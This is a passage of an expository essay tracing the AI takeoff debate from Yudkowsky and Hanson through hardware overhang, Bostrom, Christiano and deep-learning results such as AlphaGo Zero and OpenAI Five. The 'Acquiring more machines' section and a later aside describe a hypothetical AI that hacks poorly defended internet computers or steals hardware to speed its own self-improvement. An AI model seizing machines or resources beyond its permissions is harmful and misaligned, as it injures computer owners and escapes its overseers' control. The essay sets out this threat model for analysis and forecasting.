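The exponent k measures how much intelligence helps in gaining more of it. (Yudkowsky used the same letter for the multiplication factor of the uranium pile, which is a different quantity.) If k = 0, being more intelligent doesn't help, and I grows at a constant rate. If k = 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast.

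| k | I at t = 2 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 1.5 | infinite | – |

For any k other than 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − k)t]^(1/(1 − k)). If k is above 1, this reaches infinity at t = 1/(k − 1). Only k = 1 gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, so if a gradual takeoff has to look like a faster version of today's economy, the keyhole is a single value of k. But across the wide range of values below 1, intelligence keeps rising indefinitely while its percentage growth rate falls. For it to level off like the compiler, the opportunities for improvement would have to run out. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for another outcome, in which self-improvement only speeds up progress by some multiple.

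Even a k above 1 doesn't guarantee a quick rise, because the equation doesn't specify whether t is in hours or decades. Suppose k = 1.5 and the machine initially improves by 10% a year, so that dI/dt = 0.1 × I^1.5. Its intelligence takes almost six years to double and 18 years to grow a hundredfold, and goes to infinity two years later. This rise ends very abruptly, but people would have warning for most of two decades.

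Yudkowsky could reply that his claim is about human timescales. Chips are so much faster than neurons that self-improvement might take seconds or millennia, and there is no reason for it to take a convenient number of years. This reply would be strong if the AI started improving itself at an arbitrary speed, but in his own account human programmers improve the program until it can take over. When the AI is doing half of the work, progress is only twice as fast as the programmers could manage alone, which is still a human timescale. A sudden rise would then require the AI's share of the work to jump. That might happen when it learns to do AI theory, though the equations give no reason to think it would learn this all at once.

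Hanson objected that "recursive" seemed to mean any loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next, and that such loops are common. For example, better transport allows larger markets, which support more specialists, some of whom improve transport. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about Intel, where the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every 18 months. He guessed that a doubling might take 19 months if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and 17 months if they had computers from ten years in the future. That loop is weak, but if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

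In this second case, let y be the amount of thinking time the engineers have had, and suppose chip speed grows as e^y. Then

dy/dt = e^y, and so y = −ln(C − t)

which goes to infinity at the finite time C. This is the same runaway sum of ever shorter doublings as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. He again denied that it was realistic, and pointed out that physics would stop it at some point. A ten-year pause in chip progress wouldn't necessarily slow it much, though. If the engineers were already running at a thousand times human speed, the pause would last less than four days on the calendar.

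Hanson called this model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. He compared the argument to a business plan in which half of all possible demand curves lead to billions in profit, so that even a 0.1% chance of success justifies the investment. Investors are right to be sceptical, because very few million-dollar ventures make billions, however many possible demand curves would allow it. Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would fail to take off, but that Google and Microsoft exist, so no universal law prevents explosive success. His reply shows that an explosion is possible, which Hanson had not denied, but not that one is likely.

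*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post on the same argument, also objects to treating schematic differential equations as if they meant something. It adds that a program at 25% of the maximum possible efficiency can double that efficiency only twice. Nobody knows how close to the limit the first AGI would be, so it could have room for many more doublings. But at some point the program would need more hardware, and Yudkowsky thought it could get that quickly too.

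### Acquiring more machines

In the post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described a moderately capable general AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years, and to anyone watching it appears to have stopped. The AI therefore looks for weaknesses in operating systems and network software, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought this might require only fairly simple reasoning about millions of bytes of machine code, which a program could do much more easily than a person. The AI could also get more computers legally by finding a service with almost unlimited demand, renting a huge number of machines, and using half to pay the bills and half for itself.

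This makes the AI much larger but no cleverer. Yudkowsky allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would shrink the fifty years to five, still far from weeks. To explain the rest of the acceleration, he returned to the uranium pile. Adding uranium to a pile too small to sustain a reaction can start one, although every neutron behaves as it did before. In the larger pile, a smaller share of neutrons escape without hitting anything and more split another atom, so the multiplication factor rises above 1. Similarly, he argued, every improvement the AI makes to its code now runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so it has more impact and is more likely to lead to others.

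This comparison works only if the extra machines let the AI find improvements it would otherwise have missed. If they only help it find the same improvements sooner, each one still leads to as many others as before, and a process that was going to fizzle out will do so earlier. Extra computers would help a great deal with discoveries that require large experiments, but less with a proof that needs one good idea. The work must also divide well among machines with slow connections, which is easier for testing thousands of separate designs than for running one large mind. Yudkowsky didn't claim that hardware alone was enough, and said he wouldn't fear Cyc, Lenat's common-sense database, on a computer the size of the Moon.

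This is the most concrete reason in the 2008 posts to expect a sudden takeoff. It requires a large stock of computers that the AI can get hold of and that nobody is already using as effectively, but it doesn't require new chips or a precise law of returns. The sudden rise could interrupt even a slow, steady process of self-improvement. Because the AI starts on a thousand processors, the argument would still work if AGI could never run on a desktop computer.

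### How small the computer could be

Yudkowsky made his estimate for a desktop in a comment under one of Hanson's posts, while discussing Moravec's forecasts. In 1988 Moravec had predicted how powerful supercomputers would be in 2008, and that they would match the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the first prediction was roughly right but that Moravec's figure for the brain was too high. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He thought something substantially smaller would probably be enough if a superintelligence designed the mind. He called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

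He gave two reasons. He no longer thought evolution had been all that clever in designing the brain, and he thought the brain's methods must be very inefficient because neurons are limited to about 100 steps a second. *Hard Takeoff* develops the second point. Anything the brain does in about a second has to take fewer than roughly a hundred sequential steps, so the brain relies on billions of neurons working at once. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel work consists of looking up stored answers, because there is no time to work them out. A 2008 processor could take 2 billion steps a second, 20 million times as many as a neuron, and might not need so many shortcuts. He suggested in that post that a medium-sized cluster with less total computing power than a brain could still think much faster than a person.

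By Moravec's figure for home computers, a 2008 desktop had about a thousandth of the computing power in even the lowest common estimate for the brain, and the 1996 machine had about a hundred-thousandth. A computer's fast steps can make up some of that gap, depending on what the brain's neurons are doing. They help more where the brain duplicates work or stores answers it could have calculated than where it has millions of separate things to process. Yudkowsky didn't estimate how much of the brain's work is of each kind, so his two reasons make a smaller figure plausible but don't favour 1996 over 2006.

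In a later remark that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky mentioned both a 286 chip and a home computer from 1995. The 286, which Intel introduced in 1982, can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, and many home computers of 1995 had no more than that. That is enough for the plain text of about thirty novels, but it would have to hold the program, everything the mind knew well and whatever it was thinking about. A hard disk could store more, but it would be slower to read. Byrnes expects a single modern gaming card to be enough for AGI, but such a card has vastly more memory and speed than either of these machines had.

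Vision is another difficulty, because Moravec's figures for the retina imply processing about ten million points a second. A home computer of the mid-1990s could run only about ten instructions per point, a tenth of what he thought necessary, even if it did nothing else. A 286 ran at most a few million instructions a second, too few to process every point even once. A clever program could reduce the work by using smaller images or examining only the interesting parts, and a mind can be intelligent without sight, but a machine that relied on these shortcuts would struggle to match everything a person can do.

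### Growth modes and untested abstractions

Hanson's larger objection was to Yudkowsky's way of reasoning about the future. He preferred to start from long-run growth. In his account, growth had been fairly steady for long periods but had suddenly sped up a few times, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the timing and size of these changes, Hanson estimated that another might be due within a century. The change would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later history of these arguments, describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with one technology leading to the next over decades. That is how he thought inventions accumulate, but the description understates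 how abruptly he expected growth to change.

Yudkowsky answered that a trend is only as reliable as whatever causes it. Chips had improved steadily while human engineers designed them, and he saw no reason to expect the same curve if the designers thought a million times faster. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

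They disagreed more about what should replace the trend. Hanson pointed out that any account of the world leaves out most of the details, and that the right ones to leave out depend on its purpose. For example, a hammer's weight matters to someone carrying it, but its colour matters to someone hanging it on a wall. He relied on concepts from the study of economic growth because hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing them against data and against one another, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his concept of optimisation himself. Hanson thought people should test new ideas on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to something as remote as superintelligence.

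Hanson had already tried such a test in June 2008, on an earlier statement of Yudkowsky's theory. As Hanson understood it, an entirely new process of optimisation, such as natural selection or human culture, should speed up progress the most. Improvements to such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should speed it up less, and all other innovations least. Hanson didn't find this pattern in history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

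Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to explain how fast a process finds better designs, and that populations and harvests are poor measures of this. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and the same territory would then support fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if the theory didn't connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to other data, because otherwise he couldn't see why anyone would have much confidence in it. Yudkowsky said that a loose theory was good enough for an easy question, and he thought the question of whether self-improvement would happen to fall in the narrow range that allows a gradual takeoff was easy. The table of exponents suggests that the question is harder than he thought.

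Yudkowsky was more persuasive when he examined the economists' tested concepts. One well-known model of growth assumes that people get new ideas by combining old ones. Taking 100 ideas three at a time gives 161,700 combinations, so the world runs short of researchers long before it runs short of ideas. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model's predictions rely only on that last conclusion, so any other theory in which ideas outnumber the people to explore them would fit the data equally well. The data therefore don't show where ideas come from. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson explained that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed.

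Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, which is between having more researchers and having faster ones. A hundred times as many programmers don't finish a project a hundred times sooner, but programmers who think a hundred times as fast might. Someone with chips a hundred times faster could run either more researchers or faster ones, so research should speed up at least as much as it would with faster ones. Hanson agreed that a model of the research sector could reasonably treat workers' speed differently from their number. He still put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

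## Hardware overhang and the formal versions of the argument, 2010 to 2018

If AI depends on an undiscovered idea, chips will keep getting cheaper while people look for it, and far more computing power may be available than the program needs by the time someone writes it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined this possibility, starting from a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge had all made in some form. In their forecast, cheap computers will exceed the brain's computing power within several decades, programmers will probably write the software within two decades after that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the middle step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

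In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) thought the critics had a point. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Faster machines had helped with chess and computer vision, though better software often brought larger jumps. Sandberg took this as a sign that AI depends on rare inventions that must come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten.

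How many copies of the first human-level AI a project can run depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle. If it was hardware, somebody builds the AI as soon as the largest affordable machine can run it, so the project has no computing power to spare for more copies, and growth has to wait for more chips. If it was software, the machines are already much more powerful than one human-level AI requires, and the project can run many copies at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does.

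For example, suppose that running one human-level AI at human speed would take $100 million of hardware today, but nobody knows how to write the program. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it will double ten times in 20 years, a 1,024-fold increase. If someone writes the program then, each copy will need only about $98,000 of hardware, and $100 million will buy enough for 1,024 copies. If the work can be divided up suitably, the project could instead run one mind about a thousand times faster, which would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. After only ten years, $100 million would have bought enough hardware for 32 copies.

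So software pessimists should expect AI to arrive late and then take off abruptly, while optimists should expect an earlier and gentler rise. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a rise that is both late and smooth. He thought a late, sharp rise would be dangerous because there would be little time to make the AIs docile and a strong incentive to be first. He considered slowing the improvement of chips as one remedy, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

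This argument works whether the missing software is a single idea or a thousand small inventions, because either could take 20 years. It shows only that the machine AGI needs gets cheaper the longer people wait, not that AGI will fit on a desktop computer. The copies are a one-off gain. A thousand human-level researchers would make a large laboratory, but they wouldn't outnumber the rest of the world's researchers. For the rise to continue, they would have to find improvements that lead to further improvements.

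The term has since become less precise. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That answer doesn't specify how many copies of the AI the hardware could run. The post suggests a different meaning, that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger.

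### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state his side of the 2008 debate in a form others could test. He asked what returns an AI would get on "cognitive reinvestment" (using its thinking to improve its thinking), and whether those returns would be above or below the break-even point, as in the uranium pile.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more work, so w units of work return only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 and the next 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. He attributed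 roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", returns are far above the break-even point and the AI can reinvest them quickly.

Spare hardware matters for quick reinvestment because building a chip factory takes too long. As in 2008, Yudkowsky expected the AI to use existing computers, and he didn't want his case to depend on chips continuing to improve. He also worried that a group excited by early results might run a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much hardware and push its returns above the break-even point, but he saw very little way to estimate how likely this was.

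His main evidence came from human evolution. By his rough dates, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years to get from there to modern humans. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. The human brain is also only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times.

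Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking isn't worth much, evolution should then favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concluded that better designs had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This is good evidence that returns didn't fall steeply on the way to human intelligence, but it comes from a single lineage and is weaker evidence about what happens above the human level. For that, Yudkowsky relied on signs that people think inefficiently, such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He saw no reason for further progress to become difficult just after a machine matched human intelligence.

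He also had to assume that a path that was easy for evolution would be easy for engineers. If people took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they took another 90 to reach human level, because natural selection had needed far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to humans. He admitted that engineers might instead find the early stages much easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier.

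Evidence from technology was mixed. Intel put exponentially more research into each generation of chips, and the chips' power grew even faster. But in many sciences, exponentially growing effort seemed to produce about the same amount of progress each year. Yudkowsky agreed about science but blamed social factors, which he suspected were diluting researchers' contributions about as fast as new researchers arrived. An AI might avoid those problems, but if science has slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, an AI will face the same difficulty. Totals for effort and progress aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Later work, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, returns to the question for AI software.

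Yudkowsky also took seriously an objection close to Hanson's emphasis on content. The objection was that humans may be so far ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they crossed the threshold of being able to pass knowledge on. If that threshold can be crossed only once, there is no reason to expect a similar gain from AI. Yudkowsky answered that people may be only 1% of the way past it, since they can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another as AIs might. He conceded that the first 1% could be worth more than all the rest.

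He was much less certain about the details than he might have seemed in his 2008 posts. He thought the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last seconds or years. The ability an AI needed to start it was probably well above that of an improved compiler, but significantly below that of a fast, highly parallel version of the mathematician John von Neumann. He still leaned toward a local takeoff, mostly because he expected large returns, but Hanson had moved him somewhat. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, which made it easier for him to imagine a world of many AIs trading improvements. He proposed that researchers write out each side's assumptions as growth curves and discard those that contradict history, though he thought an early attempt would most likely give the answer "Dunno".

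### Bostrom's formula and the last missing piece

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described the speed of a takeoff with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He expected a fast or moderate takeoff.

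The formula is true by definition, so it yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about how optimisation power and recalcitrance change. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once an AI neared human level, because more people would invest in it and it would eventually reach a "crossover", after which most of the optimisation power would come from the AI itself. If optimisation power is then proportional to intelligence, the formula behaves like the growth equation dI/dt = I^k, where k is 1 if recalcitrance is constant and 0 if it rises in proportion to intelligence.

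*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, shows how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches and the company makes searching 10% faster, its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Engelbart's team also found that its improvements did little to speed up the next ones.

Recalcitrance is harder to predict, and Bostrom's discussion of it comes closest to the basement story. He considered a case in which one key insight eludes programmers until long after everything else is ready. When somebody finds it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. As a toy calculation, let ability be the product of four scores, for hardware, stored knowledge, supporting software and a general method of learning, with a score of 1 for each giving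 human-level ability. Suppose the first three scores are all 3, but the fourth is 0 because nobody has a working method of learning. The product is 0, and it stays there however much the other parts improve. When somebody finds a method that scores 1, the product becomes 27.

Before the discovery, recalcitrance seems extremely high, since years of work have no visible effect. Afterwards it may be low, because many cheap improvements have become worth making. Buying a thousand more computers for a program that doesn't work, or tuning its code to run faster, achieves little. Once it works, its owners can do both. Bostrom saw a similar possibility with brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain into software. If scanning the brain is the last obstacle, computers may be plentiful by then and programmers may have paid little attention to efficiency.

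Bostrom also described a content overhang, the material, such as libraries and the internet, that people have already produced and a new AI could absorb quickly once it understood what it read. Even if Hanson is right that minds are powerful mostly because of content, an AI may be able to copy much of that content instead of building it up over centuries. This applies only to what people have written down. One member of the reading group objected that people learn mainly from practice and setbacks, and that a person needs about 20 years of both to become a chief hardware designer.

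### Would a slightly worse program come first?

Other comments under *Superintelligence 6* contain a more damaging objection. To become a human-level reader, an AI presumably has to be a poor reader first, then a fairly good one. Its developers would surely give it most of the internet to read along the way, so it should not have so much left to learn when it reaches human level. Similarly, if computing power is cheap and makes up for weak software, a project will already be using a great deal of it. The commenter thought that both overhangs would probably be used up by the time AI reached human level, and that a single last insight rarely completes a large project of any kind.

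In the earlier example, a program that needed 32 times as much computing power as the final one would fit within the $100 million budget after ten years. If someone had found it by then, the world would have had one human-level AI in year 10 and could have run 32 copies for the same money by year 20. The more efficient program would then raise the number from 32 to 1,024, which is still a large jump, but people would have had ten years to get used to human-level AI. The thousandfold surprise happens only if nobody finds even the less efficient program between years 10 and 20.

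Chess followed this smoother course. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish, running on a 486 computer from 1994, plays as well as Deep Blue did. With the right software, a desktop computer could therefore have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. IBM instead won in 1997 with less efficient software on a much larger machine, and better programs later brought the same ability to smaller computers.

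Defenders of a sudden rise can reply that some ideas have no useful "slightly worse" version, so the learning method's score in the toy calculation may have to go straight from 0 to something near 1. The right learning method might be so unlike its predecessors that a partial version does nothing of interest, and nobody thinks it worthwhile to run one on a large computer. The objection assumes that someone will first find a method that scores 0.01, for a total ability of 0.27, which would be useful and attract investment.

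This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument depend on a threshold rather than on spare hardware. As a member of the reading group pointed out, someone who defends the overhang this way has to explain the threshold, and can't use the overhang to do it. Spare hardware would make a jump larger, but it gives no reason to expect the software to arrive all at once.

Another answer in the same discussion doesn't depend on a threshold in the design. A human-level AI might earn or steal the use of hardware that its developers couldn't get, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. This applies best to the basement team, because a government project would probably have bought as many machines as it could use long before.

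### Christiano's forecast and the record of past jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned the objection into a general forecast in 2018. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that a slightly less capable AI will probably come before an extremely capable one, and that it will already have a large effect. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post introducing the essay, he wrote that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, and thought his opponents saw some reason weak systems would be much less useful.

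Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only by comparison with faster takeoffs, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A comment on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates how abrupt a slow takeoff could be. Suppose AIs can do any work that people do, and their output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes total output from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output, which is enough to double the economy when combined with ordinary growth in human output. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although AI output rises from about 1% to 300%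 of human output in five years.

If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the economy would first double in a year that began with AI output at only an eighth of human output. It would have grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years. So the definition separates the two sides mainly by how quickly AI becomes economically important, which may have little to do with how quickly a laboratory's best system improves. A secret project could go from human level to superintelligence in a week without affecting economic output until the end.

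Kokotajlo, at the research group AI Impacts, applied the same kind of test to the history of world output, looking for doublings that came without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The years after 1300 almost qualified, because output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300. Part of the growth after 1300 was therefore a recovery, so a near miss in these figures doesn't necessarily mean that people had found a faster way to grow.

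Yudkowsky's best example of a jump was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano explained it by arguing that natural selection had not favored skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so a few simple changes could make their descendants much better at both. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they are likely to find such changes earlier, while the gains are still small. This weakens the comparison with evolution only to the extent that developers can tell which changes will help. If the right method of learning looks useless until it is nearly complete, they could miss it, and the comparison would still hold.

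AI Impacts also looked for abrupt progress in other technologies. Its researchers collected suggested examples and chose a measure for each, such as the height of the tallest structure or the power of explosives for their weight. They sized each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same gain. By 2020 they had examined nearly 40 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 others with smaller or less certain jumps.

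These counts don't give the odds for a typical technology, because the researchers looked specifically for jumps. They show that large jumps happen, so Christiano's expectation of smooth progress can only be a default. Some of the ten are also less impressive than the measure suggests. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially, so its size was no guide to its usefulness. The first nuclear weapons are a better precedent for Yudkowsky's view, since they relied on a new principle and a reaction with a real threshold. They support the possibility of an abrupt rise, but not of one produced by a small team in a basement, because they required one of the largest industrial projects in history.

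## How deep learning bore on the 2008 predictions, 2012 to 2023

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program now known as AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the computer runs the network on an example, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes each connection slightly to reduce the error.

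The Toronto team didn't invent this procedure or the other main parts of the design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), in which the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn scores the two men's predictions, argues that running the network on graphics cards mattered most. The cards let the team train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. The team also had more than a million labelled photographs to train it on.

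AlexNet partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Three people with two gaming cards suddenly beat every other group in their field, which is close to the basement story. But their ideas were mostly old, and Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". The hardware was also far more powerful than the machines Yudkowsky had mentioned. Two such cards running at full speed for five or six days could do at most about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. A mid-1990s desktop would have needed nearly 500 years to do the same amount of computation, and a 2008 desktop, by Moravec's figure, almost five years.

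Developers then made their training runs much larger. According to 1a3orn, the runs doubled in size every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing about 65,000-fold. The table converts the total compute of some runs into the time that one RTX 5090, the gaming card from 2025, would need at its peak of 10^14 FLOP/s if memory were no obstacle. The total for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, comes from Berner, Brockman and colleagues' *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

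| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | at most 1.5 × 10^18 | 4 hours |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 6.7 × 10^22 | 21 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 100 years |
| Largest runs by 2025 | more than 10^26 | more than 30,000 years |

These are the amounts developers used, which may be far more than the task required.

### AlphaGo Zero and the 2017 exchange

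In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had first learned from millions of moves by human experts. The next year, Silver and colleagues described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with random moves, played about five million games against itself over a few days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

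AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a position as input, suggests promising moves and estimates which player will win. Before each move, the program uses this output to search through possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's top suggestion. After the game, the program trains the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search selected. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better examples for the next round of training.

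Within days of DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky cited the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that people had developed Go tactics for centuries and taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero had "entirely discarded" this knowledge and played better without it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once.

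Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson on locality. Hanson expected AI to need many components from many companies, but this program was simple and came from one laboratory. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, called TPUs, or DeepMind's unusual expertise in applying published ideas. He also emphasised that in about two years Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far stronger than any of them, without redesigning themselves. He concluded that a rise resembling FOOM didn't even require self-improvement. He had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and said that reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position.

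Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. If Hanson's side now believed that the real world contains vital facts that AI can't learn quickly by practice or absorb from people, he wanted them to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs that sort lists far better than people and linear regression, which makes better predictions on many problems. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, or a product of one, and he expected researchers to find more. But most useful software combines many simple tools in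 complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was close to the last tool AGI would need.

Hanson agreed that a team might "foom" if a few simple tools, simply combined, could do most of the world's work and the team found the last of those tools. He didn't believe that a few simple tools could do this, but allowed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain and, eventually, AGI. Until AGI existed, people could look at the complexity of the broadest AI systems available, but they could learn very little from a single strong but narrow program.

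Hanson had answered a similar claim about earlier Go programs in *How Different AGI Software*, where he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make one innovation that greatly improves a product, but said that most value comes from many small ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big innovations that transform a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero should have changed his view slightly, since one change of method replaced a lot of human knowledge. But he was right that Go is an unusually favourable case, because the computer can simulate it perfectly, both players see the whole board, and the rules settle who has won.

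The speed of the learning also depended heavily on hardware. Yudkowsky mentioned that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, but it used those for playing, and training took much more hardware. When DeepMind applied the method to other games, it used 5,000 TPUs just to generate the practice games. A reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that a devoted human player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred lifetimes' worth. If the number of games is a fair measure, the program learned fast mainly because its computers played quickly, not because it learned more from each game. Other readers objected to the comparison because people learn more from studying positions than from playing many games.

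Nor did DeepMind keep its advantage for long. Within a year, Facebook researchers had released a similar program that also beat top professionals.

The method also worked for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and reached superhuman play within 24 hours. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong, since one design learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It still had to train on each game separately. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, but the same reader discussion raises doubt about how much of the win was due to the method. One participant estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and guessed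 that this would have improved Stockfish by about 240 rating points, roughly enough to close the gap. The estimate treats very different chips as interchangeable. Stockfish's developers evidently found neural networks useful, because they added a small one in 2020.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

Video games are a somewhat harder test, because players can't see everything their opponents do and have to plan over thousands of moves. DeepMind's StarCraft II program needed a head start from human data to train, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program did not. 1a3orn says both needed one, which would be a small point for Hanson.

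DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to predict the moves in recordings of human StarCraft II games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Further training against other versions of itself raised it above 99.8%. During that training, the researchers penalised it for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a human strategy.

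They did this because trial and error rarely discovers a whole new strategy. A program that has learned to fight well with ground troops will lose more often if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so it will learn to avoid aircraft. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to happen to take thousands of suitable actions in the right order. In a simplified experiment, AlphaStar reached a rating of about 1,540 with all its human data and about 150 without any, which was below the 418 scored by the game's built-in opponent on its "very easy" setting.

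OpenAI Five, on the other hand, learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, facing its current version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Berner and colleagues also trained a second program from scratch on the final versions of the game and their code. After two months and a fifth of the computing used for the first program, it won 98% of its games against that program.

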